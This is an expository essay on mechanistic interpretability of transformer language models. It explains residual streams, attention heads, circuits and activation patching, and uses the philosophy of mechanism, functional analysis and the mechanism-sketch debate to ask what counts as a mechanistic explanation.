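# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behaviour

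## Neural networks, interpretability and the word "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Researchers typically take something a network can do, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, break that capacity into steps, and assign each step to a component of the network. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such an explanation describes a mechanism, roughly a set of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon, and when it merely lists jobs that something in the system must be doing. Their criteria apply to neural networks as much as to cells, and it is far from obvious that the best-known interpretability results meet them.

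A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a program that adjusts the weights until the network performs well, rather than choosing each one themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the capabilities it produces.

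### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The fragments need not be meaningful. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics".

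The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and is just the sum of the starting vector and whatever the layers have added so far.

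Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from a block known as the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Write h₂ for the stream after layer 2, and a₃ and m₃ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer 3 add. Then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h₃ = h₂ + a₃ + m₃

and, going back to the starting vector h₀,

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃.

Interpretability researchers find transformers tractable in large part because this sum splits the final state into contributions, each of which comes from a known place in the network. The contributions are not independent of one another, however, because layer 3 computes a₃ from h₂, which already contains the four earlier contributions.

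Attention heads move information from some token positions to others. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at only that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into proportions that sum to one. It then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions the head draws on is separate from what it copies from them.

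The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. In the original design, the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough division of labour in which attention heads route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

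After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To produce a second token, the program appends the first to the text and repeats the whole computation.

A network's weights are the entries of its matrices, and in an ordinary deployed model they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes when it applies those matrices to a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Most experiments relevant to mechanisms change the activations and leave the weights alone.

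### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a pattern of activation that represents some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is high whenever the current token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If artificially changing that activation also pushes the output towards or away from blue things, they would conclude that the neuron corresponds to blue. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers usually look for features among directions in the space of activations, which are particular combinations of many activations. Under the survey's definition, a feature must both predict the property and causally affect what the model does with it. According to the survey, many of the features that current methods extract may not meet the causal requirement.

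A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, one attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, one neuron responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters to the behaviour. Real circuits are much messier, and researchers who report one typically do not claim it is the smallest set of components that could produce the behaviour.

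Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution. In the toy model, one would overwrite the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and the neuron would no longer receive the input that leads it to favour "Prize". The test is imprecise. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and is about to state a location. Removing an activation might spoil the answer by removing any of this information.

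Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an internal activation with the one from a different input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the activation carries information about it. If the saved activations came from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the same procedure would track the language of the prompt. Researchers often measure the shift as a difference of logits, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found activation patching sensitive to methodological details.

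*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) carries out such a patch on a working model. Unpatched, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Copying in the layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". But putting that same state directly through the unembedding step ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. Later layers apparently do further processing to produce "Paris", and the patch alone does not show what that processing is.

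### Why a full description is not an explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any prompt with elementary arithmetic, in principle by hand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that a programmer needs under 100 lines of understandable code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, so they have a complete description of the computation. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Seven years later, although the tools are far better, Barez and colleagues still write that people build these systems without fully understanding how they work.

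Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it unbeatably, and someone who knows the rules understands the play. No one has found comparable rules for Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) requires only a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. Both demands are reasonable, but compactness cannot be sufficient, because "it multiplies matrices" is a very compact description of a network and doesn't explain its behaviour.

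Critics have long used descriptions of that sort to argue that a language model cannot have some cognitive capacity because all it really does is statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call this argument the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought because it is only neurons firing. To make the argument work, the critic would have to show that nothing fitting the lower-level description could have the capacity. In the second part of their work, Millière and Buckner apply the point to explanation. One could in principle write a language model out as one enormous composite function, but that formula would be "useless" as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context. Redescribing the model as matrix multiplication or next-token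 prediction is no better, because it does not identify the causal mechanisms.

These redescriptions fail for different reasons. A transformer also multiplies matrices before training, when its weights are random and its guesses are no better than chance, so the trained model's success must depend on something the untrained model lacks. "Next-token prediction" is more informative because it names the training objective and the form of the output. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts this description but argues that the word "just" understates what the models do. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers while one relies on a robust method and the other on a brittle shortcut. Both are next-token predictors, so the phrase cannot distinguish them. A full list of weights does distinguish them, but it doesn't show which weights matter to a given behaviour.

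None of this shows that language models have the disputed capacities. Millière and Buckner conclude that settling the question requires evidence about what goes on inside trained models, and that general remarks about architecture or training are not enough.

Elhage and colleagues compare the search for that evidence to a programmer trying to recover human-readable source code from a compiled program, which is complete but nearly unreadable. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: dividing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses.

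### Four senses of "mechanistic"

The researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of reverse engineering and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier and were attracting growing scepticism at the time. The term is now used much more broadly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use.

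In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. This excludes research that only tests a model's answers or only shows that an activation correlates with some property. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, as an example of research that qualifies. The broad technical sense includes any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not the description is causal.

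The other two senses are cultural. In the narrow sense, work is mechanistic if it comes from a particular community that grew up around blogs and forums. Many of its members came from outside language research because they were concerned about the risks of AI. The broad sense covers all interpretability research. Specialists in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016, and many of them adopted the label once it began to attract students and funding. The cultural senses can lead to inconsistent labelling. One popular guide classed activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper it credited with the technique as not mechanistic.

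The discussion below uses the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". Of the four senses, it is the only one in which calling a result mechanistic makes a causal claim, which the philosophers' criteria can be used to test. Barez and colleagues adopt much the same standard, requiring mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervention. Even careful writers use the word differently. Sharkey and colleagues also say that they use it technically, but they mean work on how networks generalise, and they include methods that only detect correlations. Some researchers would require a complete causal pathway from input to output, a stricter rule that would exclude most of the early work, including that on induction heads. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic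 description. Many researchers work on the assumption that features encode the variables of a computation, that circuits transform and combine them, and that the circuits together implement an algorithm that people can at least partly understand.

The word "mechanism" has come into the field by two routes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that takes some variables as causes and returns others as effects. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces it to the philosophy of science, where definitions also mention parts, operations and organisation. A result can meet the causal definition without meeting the philosophical ones. If ablating an attention head destroys a behaviour, the behaviour depends on that head, but we may still not know what operation the head performs or how it works with the rest of the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026)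 make this complaint about interpretability research in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They treat causal relevance, causal role and the organisation of roles as separate findings that need separate evidence, and they warn against assuming that whatever object a method finds is a mechanism.

Three questions remain open. Are decompositions into attention heads and features mechanistic explanations, or do they only list functions and label them with the names of components? What do these decompositions leave out, and does it matter? And how far does the comparison with brains hold, given that researchers can read every connection in a neural network and rerun it with a single activation changed?

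## What makes an explanation mechanistic

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science held that to explain something was to deduce it from a law of nature. Biologists rarely did this, because they had few strict laws to cite. They explained processes such as digestion and protein synthesis by describing how each one works. In the 1990s several philosophers, now usually called the new mechanists, began to ask what such descriptions have in common.

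*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known definition of mechanisms, as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) includes other definitions. Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that a mechanism for a behaviour is a complex system whose parts produce that behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws. In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalisations that still hold when someone intervenes. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

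The three definitions differ mostly in vocabulary. Some of these philosophers write "entities" where others write "parts" or "component parts", and Kaiser points out in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that "activities", "interactions" and "operations" also play the same role as one another. All three definitions mention parts, something the parts do, an organisation, and a phenomenon that results. The real disagreements are over extra conditions. Requiring a mechanism to be regular rules out one that works only once, and requiring it to have a function rules out one that serves no purpose, such as the greenhouse effect. Glennan and others later dropped both conditions. This report adopts their minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities are responsible for the phenomenon.

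A mechanism differs from a heap in that its behaviour depends on how its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a clock, which stops working if its parts are swapped around. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, but each layer works from what earlier layers have added, so the order of the layers matters and the network is more like the clock.

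### A worked example: neurotransmission

Machamer and colleagues illustrate their definition with chemical neurotransmission. One neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on a second neuron. The second neuron then depolarises, meaning the voltage across its membrane becomes less negative.

The parts are the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarising. The organisation is partly spatial and partly temporal. The cells must be close enough for diffusion to work, the molecule must fit the receptor in shape and charge, and the steps have an order, a rate and a duration. The mechanism starts with an electrical signal in the first neuron and ends with one in the second.

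Machamer and colleagues avoid calling these conditions "inputs" and "outputs" because most of what has to be in place at the start, such as the location of the receptors, is part of the mechanism rather than something that enters it. Similarly, a transformer's weights are not part of the prompt, but any account of what happens next has to include them.

Each stage has its own mechanism. A resting neuron has a voltage of roughly −70 millivolts. When a wave of depolarisation arrives, it repels positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped section of a sodium channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. The protein bends, which moves another section into the pore, and the charges on that section make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell, and the voltage rises to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

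A reader who follows these steps can see why each leads to the next. Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, they argue, the arrows represent the continuity, and if we can't say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. "The channel opens when the voltage rises" is true, but it leaves such a gap unless we add that the charges are repelled and the corkscrew turns.

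The example also shows how mechanisms nest. The opening of sodium channels is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of neurotransmission, which is a component of most higher-level mechanisms in the brain. Similarly, a circuit in a transformer contains attention heads, and a head contains a comparison of queries with keys. One item is at a lower level than another if it is a working part of the other, whatever their sizes. How far down an explanation goes depends on the field. Molecular neurobiologists normally stop at molecules and ions and don't go down to quantum physics. Interpretability researchers normally stop at the arithmetic, without describing the transistors that carry it out.

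### How it works, how it came about, and what it does

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish etiological from constitutive explanations, using the example of the kidney's ability to regulate the concentration of the blood. An etiological explanation describes how the kidney came to have this ability, through evolution or the growth of the embryo. A constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's parts are currently organised so that it regulates the blood. For a neural network, an etiological explanation would describe the training data and training process. Explanations in terms of circuits and features are constitutive, since they concern how the trained network does what it does.

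A constitutive explanation has to do more than redescribe the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver illustrate this with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. If a balloon pops when heated with a hairdryer, the law helps to explain why, because it implies that heating made the gas expand. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because that is just what it states. Explaining the expansion requires describing the gas molecules and their collisions with the walls of the container.

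Philosophers call a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modulates them, but not the relevant causes inside. Such a model can be very accurate, and it can be a good place to start because it specifies what needs explaining. But a phenomenal description can be mistaken for an explanation, as when someone says that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep). Saying that a language model completes a sentence because it has learned to complete such sentences makes the same mistake.

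Descriptions that do look inside are often incomplete, and it matters why. A mechanism schema leaves out details that scientists can fill in. Machamer and colleagues give the example of James Watson's diagram of protein synthesis, DNA → RNA → protein, in which each arrow stands for a process that biologists can describe at length. A mechanism sketch leaves out details that nobody yet has. The two can look identical on the page, so a reader has to ask whether anyone could expand the arrows. (Some philosophers hold that every functional analysis is a sketch, a claim taken up in the next section.)

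Leaving out detail also does not make a description more general. The schema for some RNA viruses, RNA → protein, is just as abstract as Watson's but applies to far fewer cases. Likewise, a circuit diagram with very few details may apply to only one network.

### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) proposed a test for whether a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon or only redescribes it. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this requirement is modest. A model needs some details of the mechanism but not all of them, and adding more does not always improve it.

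Even so, the test can be hard to apply. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. In outline:

total current = C(dV/dt) + potassium current + sodium current + leak current

potassium current = G × n⁴ × (V − E)

V is the voltage across the membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. G is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, and E is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. The variable n varies between 0 and 1 with time and voltage, and n⁴ is the fraction of G available. The sodium current has the same form, with its own constants and m³h in place of n⁴.

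Most of the Hodgkin-Huxley model maps easily onto the neuron. Charge builds up on the membrane, and sodium and potassium ions cross it. The variables n, m and h are harder to map, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose their powers and equations to fit recordings, long before anyone had identified an ion channel. They noted that n⁴ would make sense if four particles had to be in the right place before potassium could cross, but warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this.

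Craver has argued that the model therefore did not explain how the membrane changes its conductance. Arnon Levy, another philosopher of biology, thinks the model explains more than Craver allows. In his view, the pulse depends on the combined behaviour of a huge number of gates, so a modeller can ignore the structure of any single gate and still explain the pulse.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from asking about different phenomena, since the same model can explain one mechanistically and only describe another. The model correctly explains that the voltage shoots up because sodium enters and then falls because potassium leaves. But it doesn't explain why the sodium conductance rises with the voltage, because m³h only describes the measured curve.

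The four particles also illustrate the difference between a how-possibly explanation, which describes a mechanism that would produce the phenomenon if it existed, and a how-actually explanation, which describes the mechanism that does produce it. Biologists later found that potassium channels have four voltage-sensing units, which supported the idea, but in 1952 nobody could distinguish it from other ideas that would have fitted the same curve.

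In *Causal Concepts in Biology*, Lauren Ross (2021) also distinguishes mechanisms from pathways. A pathway is a sequence of causal steps along which something flows, as when a cell converts one chemical into another and then another. Describing a pathway is like drawing a road map, which shows which places connect and in what order but not how anything gets from one to the next. Describing a mechanism is more like opening up a machine. Knowing a pathway is useful, especially for blocking it. But researchers who trace how information about "Colosseum" moves between positions in a network and then to the output may have found a pathway without knowing what the components along it do with the information.

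### Do these constraints exclude enough?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the new mechanists have failed to separate good explanations from bad ones. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter when exposed to it. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter molecules bind to receptors, channels open, and sodium enters. A wave of depolarisation then travels to the far end of the cell, where calcium enters and the cell releases its own neurotransmitter.

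She then constructs three rival explanations, all of which describe organised parts that change in regular ways. In the first, exposure makes the membrane vibrate, and calcium then enters at the far end. The vibration always occurs in her example but has no effect on neurotransmitter release. The second divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next until the neuron releases neurotransmitter. The third describes the whole process atom by atom.

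The mechanists answer these problems by requiring causal relations, genuine components, and a description at the right level, usually the one just below the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall thinks these requirements name the problems without solving them.

Some mechanists say that causes are activities, but add that activities have nothing informative in common, so they can't say why the vibration doesn't count. Others borrow the philosopher James Woodward's theory that causes are, roughly, things we could manipulate to change their effects. Franklin-Hall finds this borrowing perfectly reasonable, but says that mechanists who do it add little of their own about causation.

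She spends longest on parts. Craver requires a real component to be detectable by independent methods, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions, and stable in its properties. Quarter-neurons meet all four requirements. Scientists can measure them, interfere with them and find them in any healthy brain, and the properties that matter to the neuron's behaviour are as stable as that behaviour. She argues that they also pass Craver's more sophisticated test, mutual manipulability, which is covered in the discussion of interventions. She objects to defining the right parts as whichever ones scientists use, because that would make philosophy "a science reporting task". The rule about levels fails too, since we cannot find the components one level down without knowing what a component is.

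It is easy to give an explanation of a transformer that is true and causal but tells us almost nothing about how the model works. For example, we could divide a 48-layer model into four blocks of 12 layers and say that each block changes the residual stream in turn until the last produces the answer. This explanation is causal because patching the output of any block could change the result.

Franklin-Hall calls the mechanistic account "a story half-told" but does not say that it is mistaken, which is a milder conclusion than her argument might suggest. Siegel and Craver, who do not discuss her paper, also regard how to choose the relevant parts and the level as open problems. They are content to borrow Woodward's theory because they see mechanism as a supplement to it.

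A better reply to the quarter-neuron example draws on Herbert Simon, whose work on complex systems influenced the new mechanists. He observed that such systems tend to divide into units whose parts interact more, and more strongly, with one another than with anything outside. The edge of a receptor marks the boundary of such a unit, but a line drawn a quarter of the way along a neuron doesn't, because ions and channels interact across it just as they do on either side. The quarter-neuron model also has no activities to label its arrows with. "Changes the state of" is hardly an activity, and explaining how one chunk changes the next soon requires describing channels and ions.

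This reply does not deal with the atoms, which are cohesive units with well-understood activities. For them, mechanists may only be able to say that the right level depends on what we want to know. Simon's criterion is also a matter of degree, so it will not settle every case. It could be especially hard to apply to neural networks, because engineers decide where one attention head ends and the next begins, but nothing in training requires the network's computation to divide along the same lines. Researchers have to find out whether heads, neurons or features are more like receptors or more like quarter-neurons.

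### A definition for interpretability

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the philosophers' standards to neural networks. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, rather than the larger system around it, which may choose among the tokens, call on other software or combine several models. This condition excludes explanations that rely on the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as well as most tests of what a whole system can do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction is partly an accident of how the field developed. They also point out that people mostly deal with systems, and an explanation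 of the model alone may not account for what the system does.

"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it describes a chain of causes, but it fails this condition because there is no aether. The condition excludes convenient fictions, even those that predict well. It is harder to apply to features because researchers can't observe them directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a familiar argument for believing in electrons. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the features it mentions behave as expected when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing like those features existed. This is a good reason to believe in a feature that has been thoroughly tested, but not in one supported only by a plausible label.

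A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", and explanations that only cite a general law, such as "the rod expanded because metals expand when heated". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that there be no unexplained gaps between the steps, which is much stricter than Kaplan and Craver's demand for some details. Taken literally, this requirement would exclude every mechanism sketch, and therefore much of what researchers call mechanistic interpretability. It makes more sense as a description of a finished explanation than as a test of which work belongs to the field.

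Ayonrinde and Jaburi say least about "falsifiable". Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), states in one line that explanations should yield testable predictions. This condition excludes accounts that could fit any result. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head is responsible for a behaviour, ablates it, and finds that nothing changes. The researcher might reply that other heads have taken over. That may well be true, but it saves the claim only if the researcher can say which heads, and what should happen when someone ablates those too.

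### Five things to look for

The tests in later sections use five requirements drawn from this literature. The invented circuit from the previous section, which a model uses to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", illustrates what an explanation must do to meet them.

1. A defined phenomenon. The account should say exactly what the network does and on which inputs. "Completes 'Nobel Peace' with 'Prize'" will do, whereas "knows about prizes" will not, because it leaves open which components are relevant.

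2. Identified parts. In the example these are one attention head and one neuron. There should be some reason to treat them as real units of the computation, beyond the fact that the architecture or the researcher's method happens to divide the network there.

3. Specified activities. The head copies information about "Nobel", and the neuron uses it to raise the score of "Prize". If the account said only that both components "matter", it would be a sketch at best.

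4. Specified organisation. The head is in an earlier layer than the neuron and writes to the position that the neuron reads. Without these facts we would have a list of parts, and could not tell why they produce "Prize" together when neither would alone.

5. Evidence that this is how the system actually works. A simple algorithm that gives the same answers as the network is only a how-possibly explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behaviourally faithful, and reserve the term "explanatorily faithful" for an account whose intermediate steps match the network's own activations. For the "Nobel" circuit, researchers would need to show that the head really carries this information, that the neuron really uses it, and that the model does not get to "Prize" by some other route.

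## Functional analysis and its relation to mechanism

Psychologists explain many mental capacities without naming any part of the brain. They might say that people understand a sentence by recognising the words, working out the grammar and combining the meanings. This breaks one capacity into simpler ones without identifying which cells carry them out. Explanations of language models often take the same form. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations describe a mechanism, describe part of one, or do something else.

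### Cummins on what a function explains

The standard account of functional explanation comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). On this account, the heart's pumping explains how the circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. Earlier philosophers, including Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, had assumed that a thing's function explains why the thing is there, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Cummins objected that an artificial pump would circulate blood just as well, and that the heart's pumping isn't what put the heart there.

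A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler capacities which, exercised in an organised way, amount to the first. In the circulation of blood, for example, the heart pumps, the arteries carry blood away from it, and the veins bring it back. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, use the same example and go a level further down, dividing the heart's job among the atria, ventricles and valves. Cummins thought that, ideally, the process should continue until the remaining capacities fall under general laws, as the tendency of some objects to rise in water falls under Archimedes' principle.

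His definition of a function runs roughly as follows:

x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s does G, if and only if x can do F in s, and A adequately explains how s does G partly by citing x's capacity to do F.

On the functional-analysis view, a component has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system containing it. The heart makes a thumping noise, but the noise plays no part in explaining how blood moves, so making noise is not a function of the heart relative to circulation. It would be a function relative to a psychological analysis if psychologists ever explained some mental capacity by citing the sound of the heartbeat. Similarly, an attention head has a function only relative to some capacity of the network that we are trying to explain.

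A functional analysis can be true but explain little. For example, the noise of the circulatory system can be analysed into the sounds made by each of its parts. Cummins suggests that an analysis is more interesting when the sub-capacities are much simpler than the original capacity and different from it in kind, because more of the explanation then depends on how they are organised. His favourite example is a device that solves logic problems although its parts can only store ones and zeros.

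A sub-capacity does not always need a part of its own. In the circulatory system, each job has an organ as its role filler. But Cummins also describes someone who knows nothing about cookery and bakes a cake by following a recipe whose steps take no special skill. The whole cook does the stirring, so it makes no sense to look for a part of the cook that stirs.

In a 1983 book Cummins added that a system must instantiate the analysis. A grammar that correctly predicts which sentences a speaker will accept doesn't explain the speaker's ability unless the speaker instantiates that grammar. Angius and colleagues take Cummins to mean that every sub-function needs a component that performs it. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) reads him more loosely, and quotes his remark that analysing the capacities of a whole system seems to put "no constraints at all" on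 its parts. On the looser reading, we only need independent evidence that the system has the sub-capacities. For example, if we cite the abilities to multiply and to copy numbers to explain a child's ability to divide, we should check separately that the child can do both.

The example of the cook supports Weiskopf's reading. But the stricter demand is right for anyone who wants to know how a particular network produces its answers, because many different sets of sub-capacities could produce the same answers.

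### The argument that functional analyses are sketches

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analysis is not a separate kind of explanation at all. Piccinini, in the blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, calls functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they are mechanistic explanations with something left out. The argument goes like this:

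1. A functional analysis explains a capacity by citing sub-capacities. If the sub-capacities are real, and not just a convenient way of dividing up the task, then some component or configuration of components must have them.

2. The analysis therefore constrains which structures could do the job. Whatever pumps the blood must be able to push fluid in one direction, so it can't be a sponge.

3. But the analysis does not specify the structures. Many kinds of pump would fit.

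4. A description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structure is a mechanism sketch.

5. So a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, and it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once somebody fills in the missing structure.

If psychological explanations are functional analyses, it follows that they are incomplete mechanistic explanations. Bantegnie (2020), in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, uses face recognition as an example. A psychologist might propose that the mind has a component that stores the faces a person has seen, and a neuroscientist might then find that part of the fusiform face area, a brain region, stores them. According to Piccinini and Craver, the neuroscientist has filled in the psychologist's explanation rather than offered a rival to it.

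According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), most critics of the argument accept that functions and structures depend on each other, since nothing can pump without being some sort of object. But they deny that a description of the function is therefore incomplete until it includes the structure.

### Can a function explain on its own?

Lawrence Shapiro, one of these critics, appeals to a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number, and pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. Response times were equal whether or not the number was on the list. If participants had checked the list in order and stopped at a match, they would have answered faster, on average, when the number was there. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they answer, even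 after finding a match. This explains the equal times, and it's hard to see how adding facts about neurons would improve the explanation.

Rumana concedes the point for questions of the form "why this rather than that?", where very little is relevant to the answer. But a full explanation of one person's response on one occasion would have to cite everything that made a difference to it, which certainly includes neurons. The sketch argument works if it is restricted to explanations of that sort, but this greatly narrows its scope, because scientists seldom want to know everything that made a difference to a single event.

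Critics also point out that different structures can perform the same function, which is known as multiple realisation. A generalisation about function might hold across animals or machines that have little structure in common, and adding the details of any one of them would make it less general. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied that such generalisations are unreliable. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and what we learn from samples of one need not hold for the other. Both sides have a point. It can be true of two language models that they keep track of which objects are in which boxes, but if they do it by different means, finding out when one makes mistakes may tell us little about the other.

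Weiskopf goes further than Shapiro and denies that the elements of a good functional model must correspond to distinct parts. One of his examples is a 1992 model of how people recognise objects. It extracts edges, finds features such as corners, builds up an arrangement of simple shapes such as blocks and cylinders, and then identifies the object. Like people, the model still recognises objects well when their size changes or the image is mirrored, and does worse when the picture is rotated. Yet the brain may have no separate area for each of these stages. The model also contains links that carry signals at infinite speed. Its designers knew this was impossible, but they needed a way to make distant units fire together.

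Weiskopf argues that models like this one can explain. Researchers can test them, make them more or less detailed, and use them to work out what would happen under other conditions. He accepts that some will turn out to be mechanism sketches, but sees no guarantee that all will.

The infinitely fast links are the weakest part of his case. They may help to explain what follows when distant units fire together, but they can't explain how the units come to do so. His point about the stages is better. Mechanists can answer that a component need not be in one place, and Piccinini and Craver's phrase "configurations of components" already allows for this. But in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein reports Michael Silberstein's worry that if mechanists no longer require parts that can be localised, almost anything will count as a mechanism, and calling an explanation mechanistic will tell us very little.

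Craver mainly objects that, without parts, purely functional explanations don't let us distinguish how a system might work from how it does work. This seems too strong, since response times alone gave Sternberg evidence against a search that checks the numbers in order and stops at the first match. A commenter on Piccinini's blog post makes a similar point about Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's model of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. According to the commenter, the model predicted people's behaviour with roughly 90% accuracy, which would be a surprising coincidence if it explained nothing.

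But behaviour rarely narrows the possibilities to one. If Sternberg's participants had compared the test number with the whole list at once, instead of one entry at a time, they could still have taken equally long whether or not the number was on the list. Examining what happens inside the brain would help a great deal in telling these two procedures apart.

Bantegnie is sympathetic to the sketch thesis but thinks Piccinini and Craver defend it in the wrong way. Their reasons concern how psychologists should support their theories, whereas the thesis is about what psychologists' explanations are. Better evidence would be historical, such as a record of psychologists gradually replacing functional terms with terms for neural structures.

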